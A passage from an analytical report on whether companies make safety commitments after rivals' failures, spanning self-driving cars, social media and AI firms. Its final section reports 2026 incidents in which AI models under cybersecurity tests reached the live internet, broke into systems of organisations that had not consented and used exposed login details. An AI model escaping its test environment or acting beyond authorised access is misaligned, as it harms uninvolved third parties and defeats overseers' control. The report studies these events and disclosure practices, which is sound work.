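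Of the joint commitments, the consortium's standards for test drivers most closely matched what had failed at Uber, but they covered only half of the problem. They left out how the software behaves, which companies were supposed to evaluate in simulations and on test tracks before going on public roads. The standards were also "entirely voluntary", and part of their content was not new. SAE had published guidance on training and overseeing test drivers in March 2015, three years before Uber's crash. Ford and GM had described two-person crews in their self-assessments by the time they founded the consortium, so on that point the standards matched what they were already doing.

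The standards had some later influence. SAE International (2020) incorporated them into its own guidance, which it upgraded to a recommended practice. According to the AVSC, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited how Argo AI selected, trained and supervised its test drivers in 2021. Unlike a list of consortium members, an audit like this can show whether a company follows its procedures.

BMW, Daimler, Volkswagen and others published "Safety First for Automated Driving" in July 2019. VentureBeat described it as a method for designing and validating cars that drive themselves under some conditions, including how to demonstrate safety statistically and prepare for unforeseen situations. Better validation might have exposed Uber's difficulty in recognising a person crossing outside a crosswalk, although that situation was foreseeable. The paper was broad enough to have been useful even if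 the crash had not happened, so its content is weak evidence that the crash led the companies to write it.

### Pennsylvania changed what companies did

Evidence of changed conduct is better in Pennsylvania, where the state was involved. Members of its task force told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the testing guidance they published in July 2018. In that guidance, the task force asked companies to explain how they would deal with tired or inattentive drivers. For tests above 25 mph, it required either a second person in the front or extra training for a driver working alone.

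Pennsylvania's permit was voluntary, but all six companies that tested there applied for one, and the state sent every application back for more information or clarification. By the time of the NTSB report, all six were testing with two people in each car. Officials thought companies wanted the permit because it served as a stamp of approval. If so, the state's review made a voluntary commitment more valuable.

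Some of the six may have used two people even without the guidance. Arizona, where the crash happened, banned Uber from testing but did not change its rules for anyone else. Twenty months later, another company could still legally test there with one driver and without submitting an application, as Uber had done.

### Cruise and the problem of an incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise did not properly disclose the dragging in its early accounts to regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company halted its driverless operations nationwide two days later. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a federal penalty over its incomplete crash reports, and GM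 stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

Competitors could learn from two faults in the Cruise crash. The car moved off without recognising that someone was underneath it, and Cruise then left the most important fact, that the car had dragged her, out of its account of the crash.

| Date | Company | Action |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Waymo | Joined the AVSC; published an account of its first million miles without a human driver |
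| September 2023 | Waymo | Published a comparison of insurance claims with the insurer Swiss Re |
| 2 October 2023 | Cruise | Crash in San Francisco |
| 7 November 2023 | Zoox and Torc Robotics | AVSC announced them as members |
| December 2023 | Waymo | Published a comparison of its crash rates with those of human drivers over 7.1 million miles |
| September 2024 | Waymo | Opened a public website for its safety data |

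Waymo had probably planned its December study before Cruise's troubles in October. It had already published two similar analyses that year, and the study needed crash records and human comparison figures that take time to assemble. Cruise's troubles may have affected the release date or made Waymo more eager to open the website, but neither can be established from the timing alone.

The timing of Zoox and Torc's membership is also only weak evidence that the crash prompted them to join. AVSC's *Consortium Works to Advance Safer Testing, Development, and Deployment of Automated Vehicles* (2023) announced their membership five weeks after the crash, but companies may discuss membership for months before an announcement. Waymo had also joined in February, without a recent Cruise scandal to prompt it.

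None of these steps addressed incomplete reporting. A company could publish excellent per-mile safety statistics and still withhold a damaging video after a crash. A more relevant commitment would have been to give investigators all video and sensor data within a fixed time, with an outside body checking that nothing was missing.

### What the federal reporting order left for companies to add

Since June 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or systems that assist a human driver. These reports therefore no longer count as voluntary commitments, even when they come soon after a competitor's scandal.

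The order does not provide enough data to judge a company's safety. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) points out that NHTSA's data alone cannot show how often crashes happen per mile. Suppose one company reports 50 crashes and another reports 20. If the first drove 10 million miles and the second drove 1 million, the first had 5 crashes per million miles and the second had 20, even though the first reported more crashes.

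Even crashes per mile can mislead, because a company that drives mostly on quiet streets in good weather should have fewer crashes per mile than one that works in busy city centres. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that the federal reports may at first be incomplete or unverified, that several reports may describe the same crash, and that companies differ in how much they can find out about their crashes.

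Voluntary disclosure is most useful when it supplies what the federal crash-reporting order leaves out, such as miles driven by city and type of road, along with a fair comparison with human drivers on the same roads. Waymo's studies attempted this. Outsiders can check the crashes Waymo counts against the federal reports, but they rely more on the company for the mileage. The public learns something new if a competitor's failure leads a company to publish its mileage for the first time, but not if the company only republishes its crash reports with a statement about transparency.

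### Recalls since Cruise

Later incidents led more clearly to software fixes by the companies involved than to safety commitments by their competitors. Waymo recalled its software in 2024 after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck, and again after one hit a utility pole. It issued further recalls in 2025 over collisions with gates and chains, and over cars that passed stopped school buses. Zoox, which Amazon owns, paused its driverless operations after a crash in Las Vegas in April 2025 and recalled its software the following month.

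These recalls addressed particular faults, and the companies could update their fleets quickly. But each company was responding to its own incidents, and federal law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety defects. The recalls are evidence that companies fix faults once they find them, not that a competitor's failure prompts them to look for faults. Evidence of that would be Zoox testing its cars around school buses because of Waymo's recall, for example, or Waymo rechecking a manoeuvre that had gone wrong at Zoox.

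Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, after Cruise's incomplete account of its crash had harmed that company. In the crash reports it filed under a federal order that year, Tesla had the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes withheld from the public as confidential business information. Regulators still received the descriptions, but the public could see that a crash had happened and could not read Tesla's account of how.

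## What did social media companies do after scandals at Facebook?

Facebook had three scandals between 2018 and 2021 that could have led its competitors to make promises. In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. A year later, a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. In autumn 2021, Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed the company's research on how its Instagram service affected teenagers.

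After Cambridge Analytica and Christchurch, competitors joined Facebook in public commitments, but governments had asked for them in both cases. After Haugen's disclosures, each company acted separately, and companies had introduced some of the most important new protections for teenagers weeks before she went public.

### Google found a similar fault and kept quiet

Cambridge Analytica's data came from an app that used a Facebook feature for outside developers. The feature let an app collect information about its users' friends, even information the friends had marked private. Competitors with similar features had reason to check them.

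Google discovered such a fault in its social network, Google+, the same month. *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (Ikuta, 2021), a federal appeals court opinion, recounts the events as Alphabet's investors alleged them. For three years, outside developers had been able to collect details that users had marked private, including email addresses and birth dates. Google kept only two weeks of access records, so it could not tell how many developers had misused the data. It estimated that the fault had exposed the data of hundreds of thousands of people.

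In April 2018, Google's legal and policy staff warned senior executives in a memo that disclosing a fault in Google+ would probably put the company in the spotlight "alongside or even instead of Facebook". According to the investors, chief executive Sundar Pichai then approved a plan to conceal the fault. The Wall Street Journal revealed it six months later, and Google announced the same day that it would close Google+ to consumers.

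Google had declined to appear at a Senate hearing in April, saying that Facebook's problems did not involve it. After the Journal's story, Senator Grassley, who had invited Google CEO Sundar Pichai to the hearing, wrote to him that Google+ had "an almost identical feature to Facebook" (Grassley, 2018).

The appeals court ruled only that the investors' case could go ahead, so their account of the executives' motives remains an allegation. If it is right, the scandal at Facebook made Google less willing to disclose its own problem, because disclosure would have harmed the company more while the public was angry. Google did fix the fault in March, according to the documents the Journal saw. A company can learn from a rival's failure, or at least find the same fault at the same time, and still have strong reasons not to disclose the fault.

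Outside checking did not reveal the Google+ fault either, although Google already had an independent assessor for its privacy programme under an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Leaders Seek Google+ Memo on Vulnerability*, three senators asked whether Google had told the assessor about the fault before the public found out.

Twitter's public response was about advertising. On 10 April 2018 it endorsed the Honest Ads Act, a bill to extend the disclosure rules for political advertisements on television and radio to those online. The Washington Examiner noted that the endorsement came about a day after two of the bill's sponsors wrote to Twitter, and hours before Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress. Facebook had endorsed the bill the week before.

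The Honest Ads Act was introduced in October 2017 in response to Russian advertising in the 2016 election. That month, Twitter promised to open a public archive of its advertisements within weeks. When it endorsed the bill in 2018, it expected to open the archive that summer, according to VentureBeat's *Twitter endorses the Honest Ads Act* (2018). The Facebook scandal may have hurried the endorsement, but Twitter had promised the archive before the scandal and was late in delivering it.

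### Europe's disinformation code was already under way

The largest joint commitment of 2018 was the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Facebook, Google, Twitter, Mozilla and trade associations for online platforms and advertisers signed it seven months after the Cambridge Analytica story. But the European Commission had begun the work that led to the code well before the story.

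| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | European Parliament asks the Commission to examine whether a law on fake news is possible |
| 13 November 2017 | Commission opens a public consultation and starts recruiting an expert group |
| 12 March 2018 | Experts recommend principles that platforms should commit to |
| 17 March 2018 | Newspapers publish the Cambridge Analytica story |
| 26 April 2018 | Commission asks for a code of practice by July |
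| 16 October 2018 | First companies and associations sign |

In November 2017, the Commission had already scheduled a policy paper for spring 2018 (European Commission, 2017). It published the experts' call for a code in *Tackling disinformation online* (2018) five days before the scandal. The largest technology companies supported the experts' report, according to *Six Key Points from the EU High Level Group's New Report* by Jiménez Cruz, Mantzarlis and colleagues. The companies were therefore moving towards a code before the scandal.

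The European Commission's *Tackling online disinformation* (2018) cited the Cambridge Analytica scandal as a reason to doubt that platforms were protecting their users' data. It called for the code to have measurable effects by October and said the Commission might propose regulation if the results were unsatisfactory. The scandal probably made that threat more believable, but a company that wanted to avoid a law would have had reason to sign the code even without the scandal.

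The content of the code supports the same conclusion. It covered advertising on disinformation sites, the labelling of political advertisements, fake accounts, tools for users, and access to data for researchers. Nothing in these areas would have stopped an app from collecting data about its users' friends. The part on research encouraged platforms to share more data with academics, with privacy safeguards, even though an academic had collected the data that Cambridge Analytica used.

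### Large numbers that measured little

The Commission had set up the Sounding Board of the Multistakeholder Forum on Disinformation Online, a group of media organisations, campaigners, fact-checkers and academics, to comment on the code. In *The Sounding Board's Unanimous Final Opinion on the So-Called Code of Practice* (2018), the group objected that the companies had offered no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement, and concluded that the code was "by no means self-regulation". Some of its members competed with the platforms for advertising, but the criticism was easy to verify. Under the code, each signatory chose which commitments applied to it and reported on its own progress every year.

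The European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) covers the code's first twelve months. The clearest change in the platforms' conduct was in political advertising. Before the European elections of May 2019, the main platforms began labelling political advertisements in the EU and opened searchable archives of them. Between March and September, Facebook added about 444,000 advertisements to its European archive, for which campaigns had paid €31.5 million.

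Even here, the code may have had less effect than it seems, because Facebook, Google and Twitter were extending a product they had already built. All three had opened such archives in the United States during 2018, while the Honest Ads Act was before Congress.

Twitter went further in October 2019 and banned all political advertising. As a signal, the ban cost Twitter little in the EU, where certified political campaigns had brought it a total of €98,531 by the end of May that year.

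Many of the companies' other figures were impressive but hard to interpret. Google reported 314,288 actions against European advertising accounts for misrepresentation, a category that includes ordinary commercial deception. Facebook disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in three months, but that was a worldwide total, and the Commission's staff could not work out what it meant for Europe. The platforms also did not supply data showing whether their new tools led people to more trustworthy sources. The reports would not have shown an increase in disinformation, which could have happened even if a company kept nearly all its commitments.

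The Commission, which had promoted the code, still called it an important first step. In a 2021 *Special Report*, the European Court of Auditors found that the code had not achieved its goal of holding platforms accountable. According to *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, the Commission and the signatories strengthened the code in 2022, and it became a recognised code of conduct under the EU's Digital Services Act on 1 July 2025, with 42 signatories. Some large platforms have dropped parts of it, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*.

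### The Christchurch promises

The link between a failure at Facebook and a joint promise is much clearer after the Christchurch attack. On 15 March 2019, the gunman killed 51 people and streamed the attack for 17 minutes. The video stayed on Facebook for another 12 minutes, until a user reported it, according to Prothom Alo's *Tech giants vow 'transparent' measures to prevent online extremism*. People uploaded and shared it millions of times over the following days.

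Two months later, New Zealand Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern and French President Emmanuel Macron held a summit in Paris. *Christchurch summit in Paris calls for stronger action against terrorist content online* (Ukrow, 2019) describes the summit as a direct result of the livestream. Seventeen governments and several technology companies adopted the Christchurch Call, a pledge to eliminate terrorist content online. The White House declined to join, but the large American companies signed.

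On the same day, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Facebook promised nine steps. Copies of the video had also spread on YouTube and Twitter, so Google and Twitter had their own failures to answer for.

The *Joint Statement in Support of Christchurch Call*, from Microsoft, Twitter, Facebook, Google and Amazon, lists five steps for each company to take alone and four to take together. The individual steps include banning terrorist content in the terms of use, giving users a way to report it, and regularly publishing figures on removals. The joint steps include developing shared detection tools and supporting research on hate.

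The step on livestreaming dealt most directly with what had gone wrong, but the companies worded it very cautiously. They committed to "identifying appropriate checks", which "may include" vetting the people who stream, so a company could keep that promise without introducing any checks. None of the nine steps set a deadline or a maximum time for taking down a video.

Facebook made a more specific commitment about its own service, saying it would block people who broke certain rules from streaming for a set period after a first offence (Fortune, 2019). This restricts people who have already broken the rules, but it would not stop someone whose first offence is the attack.

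After Christchurch, the companies also promised a crisis protocol for sharing information during an attack. This became the job of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded in 2017. The World Economic Forum's *New watchdog funded by tech giants will fight against online extremism* (2019) recounts that they founded it under pressure from American and European governments after a series of attacks.

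In September 2019, the members announced that the forum would become a separate organisation with its own director and staff (GIFCT, 2019). Amazon, LinkedIn and WhatsApp joined. The forum's independence was limited, because the companies would fund it and run its governing board. Governments and campaigners got seats on an advisory committee. Sheryl Sandberg, then a senior Facebook executive, chaired the forum and presented the plan, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Significant progress under Christchurch Call announced at UN Leaders Week*.

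The new protocol relies on hashes, short codes that identify files. When a member finds an attacker's video, it adds the video's hash to a shared database so that other members can block matching uploads. Members use the protocol when an attacker has apparently livestreamed violence against people and the video has reached a member's platform (GIFCT, 2023). The protocol can't stop a broadcast that nobody has noticed, and it doesn't bind companies outside the forum.

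### Did removal become faster?

Later attacks provide a rough test, since some of the attackers streamed on services whose owners had signed the promises.

| Attack | Service | Live broadcast | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christchurch, March 2019 | Facebook | 17 minutes, removed 12 minutes after it ended | Millions of uploads and shares |
| Halle, Germany, October 2019 | Twitch | 35 minutes, about 5 viewers | Over 2,000 people watched a recording |
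| Buffalo, New York, May 2022 | Twitch | Removed within 2 minutes of the first shots, 22 viewers | One copy had over 3 million views |

Amazon, which owns Twitch, had signed the nine steps less than five months before the shooting in Halle, but Twitch still carried the whole stream (Segarra, 2019, *Twitch Hosted a Livestream of the German Synagogue Shooting for 35 Minutes*). GIFCT used its protocol for the first time that day, and its response was slow. According to GIFCT's published timeline, the founding members were in contact by about 5:00 a.m. Pacific time but did not confirm that there was a video until about 9:15.

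Copies of the Halle stream spread less widely than those of the Christchurch stream. Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism credited the protocol with limiting re-uploads (Tech Against Terrorism, 2019). But hardly anyone had watched the Halle stream live, so fewer people could have saved it. Tech Against Terrorism also works with the forum, so it was not a neutral source.

Twitch had clearly become faster at removing livestreamed attacks by the time of the Buffalo shooting, but the improvement is harder to measure than news reports suggested. Facebook removed the 2019 Christchurch broadcast 29 minutes after it began, whereas Twitch's two minutes were counted from the first gunshots. Fortune (2022) compared those two minutes with 17 for Facebook, but 17 minutes was the length of the Christchurch broadcast. It is also quite possible that Twitch improved because of its own failure in Halle rather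 than Facebook's.

The faster removal did not keep the video from the public. Only 22 people watched it live, but one of them saved a copy, and someone put it on Streamable, a small video site. Links on much larger sites then brought it more than 3 million views, according to Stars and Stripes' *Only 22 saw the Buffalo shooting live. Millions have seen it since* (2022). Once a viewer had saved the video, the speed of the original removal mattered less than how other sites responded. This was the main weakness of the 2019 promises, which applied only to the companies that had made them.

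The companies kept their promise to create a protocol and continued to use it. GIFCT's *CIP Activated in Response to Violent Extremist Event in Eskişehir, Türkiye* (2024) records its use five years later, after a livestreamed stabbing. GIFCT's *Incident Response Activity* explains that the forum reorganised its system for classifying attacks in 2025. GIFCT's list of activations shows how often members used the protocol, but we would need removal times for every member, measured in the same way, to tell whether they were removing content faster.

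### Teenagers, and a British deadline

On 14 September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on internal Facebook research that Haugen had copied. In one survey, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Haugen testified to the Senate on 5 October. Three weeks later, senators questioned executives from TikTok, Snap and YouTube, who stressed how their services differed from Facebook's. Senator Richard Blumenthal told them that being different from Facebook was not a defence.

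By then, all these companies had recent improvements to talk about, but the most important ones predated Haugen's disclosures and so were not responses to them. In July, Instagram had announced private accounts by default for new users under 16. On 10 August, YouTube announced that it would make teenagers' uploads private by default and turn off autoplay. Two days later, TikTok said it would stop sending notifications to younger teenagers after 9 p.m.

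A better explanation is the United Kingdom's Age Appropriate Design Code. It requires high default privacy settings for children on online services they are likely to use, and companies had to comply from 2 September 2021. The changes it required were not voluntary in Britain. Companies chose to make many of them in other countries as well, though running one version of a product can be simpler than running two.

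The measures that followed Haugen's disclosures came more slowly. In December 2021, TikTok said it was testing ways to avoid recommending too many similar videos about subjects such as extreme dieting, which was close to the problem Haugen had described. However, the Journal published an investigation of eating-disorder videos on TikTok the next day, so TikTok may have been responding to its own scandal. In August 2022, Snap introduced its Family Center, which let parents see whom their children were messaging but not what they wrote. In November 2023, YouTube limited how often it showed American teenagers recommendations for videos that idealise certain body types. This matched the problem well but came two years after the hearings.

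None of these measures addressed Haugen's other complaint, that Facebook had known about the harm and kept its research private. A competitor could have addressed it by promising to publish its own studies of teenage users, including unfavourable ones.

### Testing the features

Outsiders can test some of these protections by opening accounts as teenagers. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, did this for *Deadly by Design* (2022), using eight TikTok accounts for imaginary 13-year-olds. Its researchers paused on videos about body image and mental health and liked them. TikTok recommended suicide content to one account within three minutes and eating-disorder content to another within eight. Eight accounts are a very small sample, and TikTok objected that real teenagers don't behave like this. But a teenager who is unhappy about their body might well linger on such videos,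 and TikTok had promised to protect those users a year earlier.

In March 2023, TikTok also introduced a 60-minute daily limit for teenagers, which they could exceed by entering a passcode. Internal documents in a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general, which became public in 2024, indicated that in TikTok's tests the tool had cut average use only from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. The documents also listed improving public trust through media coverage as a measure of the tool's success. TikTok said the lawsuit quoted its documents misleadingly.

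The most thorough test of safety features examined Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, rather than its competitors. Instagram introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024, with private profiles and limits on who can contact a teenager. A year later, Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineer, published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* with academic researchers and child-safety groups. They tested 47 of Instagram's safety features and judged that 30 no longer existed or did not work, 9 worked with limitations and 8 worked as advertised. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools. The groups involved were campaigning for stricter laws, but they described their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

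Courts have since put more pressure on the companies than Haugen's disclosures alone did. In January 2026, just before a trial in Los Angeles, Snap and TikTok settled with a young woman who said social media had damaged her mental health. Meta and YouTube went to trial, and in March the jury found them negligent and awarded $6 million. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million over its claims about child safety.

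During the Los Angeles trial, Meta, TikTok and Snap agreed to let outside experts rate how well they protect teenagers, under the Safe Online Standards. This is a stronger commitment than adding a new setting, because the companies do not award the ratings themselves. Its value depends on whether the experts test the features, as Béjar did, or mainly read the companies' policies. By then, more than four years after Haugen's testimony, the companies were facing thousands of lawsuits of their own, so a rival's failure is a poor explanation for the agreement.

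### Governments brought the companies together

Social media companies made joint promises mainly when a government asked for them, whereas chemical companies wrote Responsible Care through their own trade associations, under the threat of regulation. The Commission requested the disinformation code and set its date, the leaders of New Zealand and France called the companies to Paris, and the counter-terrorism forum had begun under government pressure. No government convened the companies after Haugen's disclosures, and they released separate features on different dates.

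The Christchurch attack clearly led to the nine steps, but it did so through the summit that Ardern and Macron held. The joint promises therefore resemble the negotiated agreements that Börkey and Lévêque described, and they are weaker evidence that a rival's failure drives competitors to act. Without the summit, Google and Twitter might have promised less, or made their promises later.

Unlike a competitor, a government wants every large company to sign a commitment, including the one that failed, and companies will more readily agree on wording that requires little of any of them. Facebook signed both joint commitments alongside its rivals. Both described all the signatories in the same terms, so a competitor that was better at removing violent videos or protecting data gained no advantage from them.

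## What did AI companies do after their rivals' incidents?

OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own test records, where it found failures of its own. Both the disclosure and those failures led to the promises that followed. Rivals' failures seem to have mattered less in earlier commitments to protect teenagers who use chatbots. Most of the companies that made those commitments acted only after a lawsuit or scandal of their own.

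### Chatbots and teenagers

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Twelve days later, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, who had confided in ChatGPT.

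| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI, which announces new protections for young users |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI, which announces a separate model for teenagers |
| 14 August 2025 | Reuters reports on Meta's chatbot rules |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI |
| 29 August 2025 | Meta restricts what its chatbots discuss with teenagers |
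| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month |
| 11 September 2025 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens an inquiry into companion chatbots |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI releases its parental controls |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots |
| 17 October 2025 | Meta previews parental controls for its AI characters |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |

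OpenAI promised parental controls one week after the Raines sued it and more than ten months after Garcia sued Character.AI. If a rival's lawsuit had been enough to move OpenAI, it would probably have made the promise in late 2024 or early 2025. It also had an example to follow by March 2025, when Character.AI began offering parents a weekly report on their children's activity. OpenAI's controls let parents set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress. The alert addresses one of the Raines' main complaints, that ChatGPT had kept talking to their son about suicide without alerting anyone.

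On 16 September 2025, the day Matthew Raine testified to the Senate, OpenAI also said it would estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT and give likely minors a more restricted version. It began introducing the system in January 2026.

Meta's restrictions are harder to attribute. On 29 August, it said it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers, or to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with them. The first restriction addresses the rules Reuters had published two weeks earlier. The others are closer to the case filed against OpenAI three days earlier. But the campaign group Common Sense Media had just reported that Meta's chatbot gave harmful answers on those subjects to test accounts registered to teenagers, so Meta had its own reason to add those restrictions too.

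The FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they protected children who used their chatbots. The order came nine days after OpenAI promised parental controls, so it could have prompted that promise only if OpenAI expected the inquiry. It is a more plausible cause of the measures that Meta and Character.AI announced later, in October.

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, it requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to a machine. A state senator introduced the bill in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued Character.AI, and Garcia campaigned for it. Her case may have influenced other companies through this law, much as Bhopal influenced American chemical companies through the right-to-know law.

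Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors went well beyond what California required and lost the company users, although fewer than a tenth of its users had reported being under 18. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the ban. The day before, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Character.AI had also been fighting lawsuits of its own for a year, so the case against OpenAI adds little to the explanation.

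Companies that had faced no such case themselves offer the best test of a rival's influence. In July 2025, nine months after Garcia's suit, xAI introduced flirtatious companion characters. Anthropic, which already required its users to be adults, said in December 2025 that it was developing a way to detect minors. Anthropic's announcement fits better with the idea that rivals' failures drive commitments, but by then the FTC inquiry and the California law had made the subject hard for any chatbot company to ignore.

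Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026, shortly before its child-safety trial in New Mexico. The trial is the more obvious reason, but Character.AI's ban three months earlier may have made it harder for Meta to defend offering its own characters to teenagers.

### A search prompted by a rival

The events of summer 2026 are a better test, because Anthropic acted before it knew of any failure of its own. In the incidents the companies disclosed, AI models taking cybersecurity tests reached the live internet and got into the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part.

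Anthropic's explanation for its search is unusually believable. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began looking for the fault OpenAI had described, in which models got online from tests that should have been sealed off. If Anthropic had only wanted to look responsible, it could have published a general statement about safety, as Waymo did after the Uber crash, without risking the discovery of break-ins that nobody else had noticed.

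Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have gone on missing the break-ins for some time. They had occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs, the earliest in April, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected them.

OpenAI's failure clearly affected when Anthropic searched its records, but Anthropic might have searched them that summer anyway. On 4 August, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that in 10 of its 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 actions it catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the institute would have discovered this without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to search its records twelve days later than it did.

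Other companies wanted to know more about what had happened at OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported growing calls for a fuller account three days after the disclosure. These calls fit the learning motive, since a company needs details to check its own systems, but they also keep attention on a competitor.

OpenAI gave some of those details within a week. On 28 July, it said that it had shut down and encrypted the unreleased model involved and had found a small number of cases in which its models had used exposed login details on other services. It also promised a technical report. OpenAI made these commitments after its own incident, so they aren't evidence of how rivals respond, but they gave rivals more to check.

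### One contractor, four companies

Anthropic's three incidents all occurred in tests built by Irregular, a company that checks AI models for security risks before release. Irregular also worked for OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, published its report on 30 July and encouraged other companies to do similar reviews. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to an Irregular spokesperson, Irregular notified all the companies concerned in late July.

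| Company | When the public learned | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | OpenAI identified its models as the source of a break-in that Hugging Face had already reported |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Meta | 5 August | Meta announced it, after Irregular had notified its customers |
| Google | 18 September | Google confirmed it after The Wall Street Journal asked |

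OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, and it served as a warning to Anthropic because Anthropic ran similar tests, also with its models' usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI had run the test itself, so the warning did not depend on the two companies sharing a contractor, Irregular. But once Anthropic had traced its own incidents to Irregular's tests, every other Irregular customer had reason to suspect that its models had done the same.

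Irregular later confirmed that incidents at all four companies, including some at OpenAI other than the Hugging Face break-in, stemmed from the same issue. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the pattern was therefore largely a problem at one supplier rather than four separate losses of control. Irregular has an interest in that reading, because one resolved issue sounds better than a series of breaches. Still, Meta and Google learned of their incidents after a notice from a contractor, so their disclosures do not count as two more cases of a company searching because a rival had failed.

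Meta said that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) noted that the announcement followed "similar incidents at rivals". Anthropic's report six days earlier had made disclosure more attractive. It showed that a company could admit to such an incident and survive the publicity, and it named Irregular, which made journalists more likely to question Irregular's other customers.

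Disclosing the incident still brought Meta questions from Congress. Within days, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to the company that the incident raised "fundamental questions" about its safeguards, including how it monitors tests and who may authorise weaker protections during them. Companies that had not yet disclosed an incident could see that disclosure would bring them similar questions.

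In May, Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems during Irregular's tests. Google said nothing publicly until September. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge, Google explained that it did not consider the episode "misalignment", meaning a model pursuing something its developers did not intend. Google called it a case of mistaken identity and said the model had acted appropriately by stopping.

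Anthropic took much the same view of its own incidents in July, which it thought were closer to operational mistakes than to misalignment, but it disclosed them anyway. The diagnosis alone therefore does not explain Google's silence. Google may have had a higher threshold for public disclosure, or hoped that attention would stay on its rivals, as it allegedly did in 2018 when it found the fault in Google+. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) describes the silence as lasting months. If Google first learned of the incidents from Irregular, it lasted about seven weeks.

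According to Sabin, Google contacted the affected organisations and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests. The learning motive predicts repairs like these, and Google made them without a public promise.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company timed its report to follow its customers' public comments. That is normal courtesy to clients, but it delayed the information for everyone else. By the time the report came out, Irregular had fixed the problem in its own tests, but other testing companies, which could have made a similar mistake, had to wait for its fuller account.

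### xAI and Microsoft

xAI and Microsoft are not among the four companies whose incidents Irregular confirmed. They may not have had any, or may not have used the same tests. Neither company's commitments that summer show a clear response to OpenAI's failure.

Microsoft, Google and xAI had already agreed to give the US government early access to their models for security checks. The Star's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* (2026) reported this on 5 May, eleven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure in July. By 5 May, the government's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. These tests were therefore not a reaction to the incidents.

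In August, Microsoft and other companies reviewed a new White House framework for testing advanced models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the government would share the framework only with a select group of companies. Outsiders cannot check whether a company is following rules they have not seen, so the public learns very little from a company's participation. xAI's main public commitment after the incidents was signing the September White House accord, described below.

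### Which of Anthropic's promises came from which failure?

A month after Anthropic's first promises, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described what the company had done and added further measures. Some measures clearly responded to Anthropic's own incidents, some drew on OpenAI's, and some had begun months before either company's incidents.

| Measure | Timing | Most likely cause |
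|---|---|---|
| Company-wide security effort, with about 150 product engineers reassigned | From April | Neither company's July disclosure |
| Month-long freeze on changes to training environments | From April | Neither company's July disclosure |
| Search of test records | From 23 July | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Pause in cybersecurity tests | From 23 July | Anthropic's own incidents |
| Stronger isolation for high-risk tests | By 31 August | Both; Anthropic cited OpenAI's case |
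| Pause in higher-risk training | Several weeks, by 31 August | Probably both |
| Rules for outside testers | By 31 August | Anthropic's own incidents |

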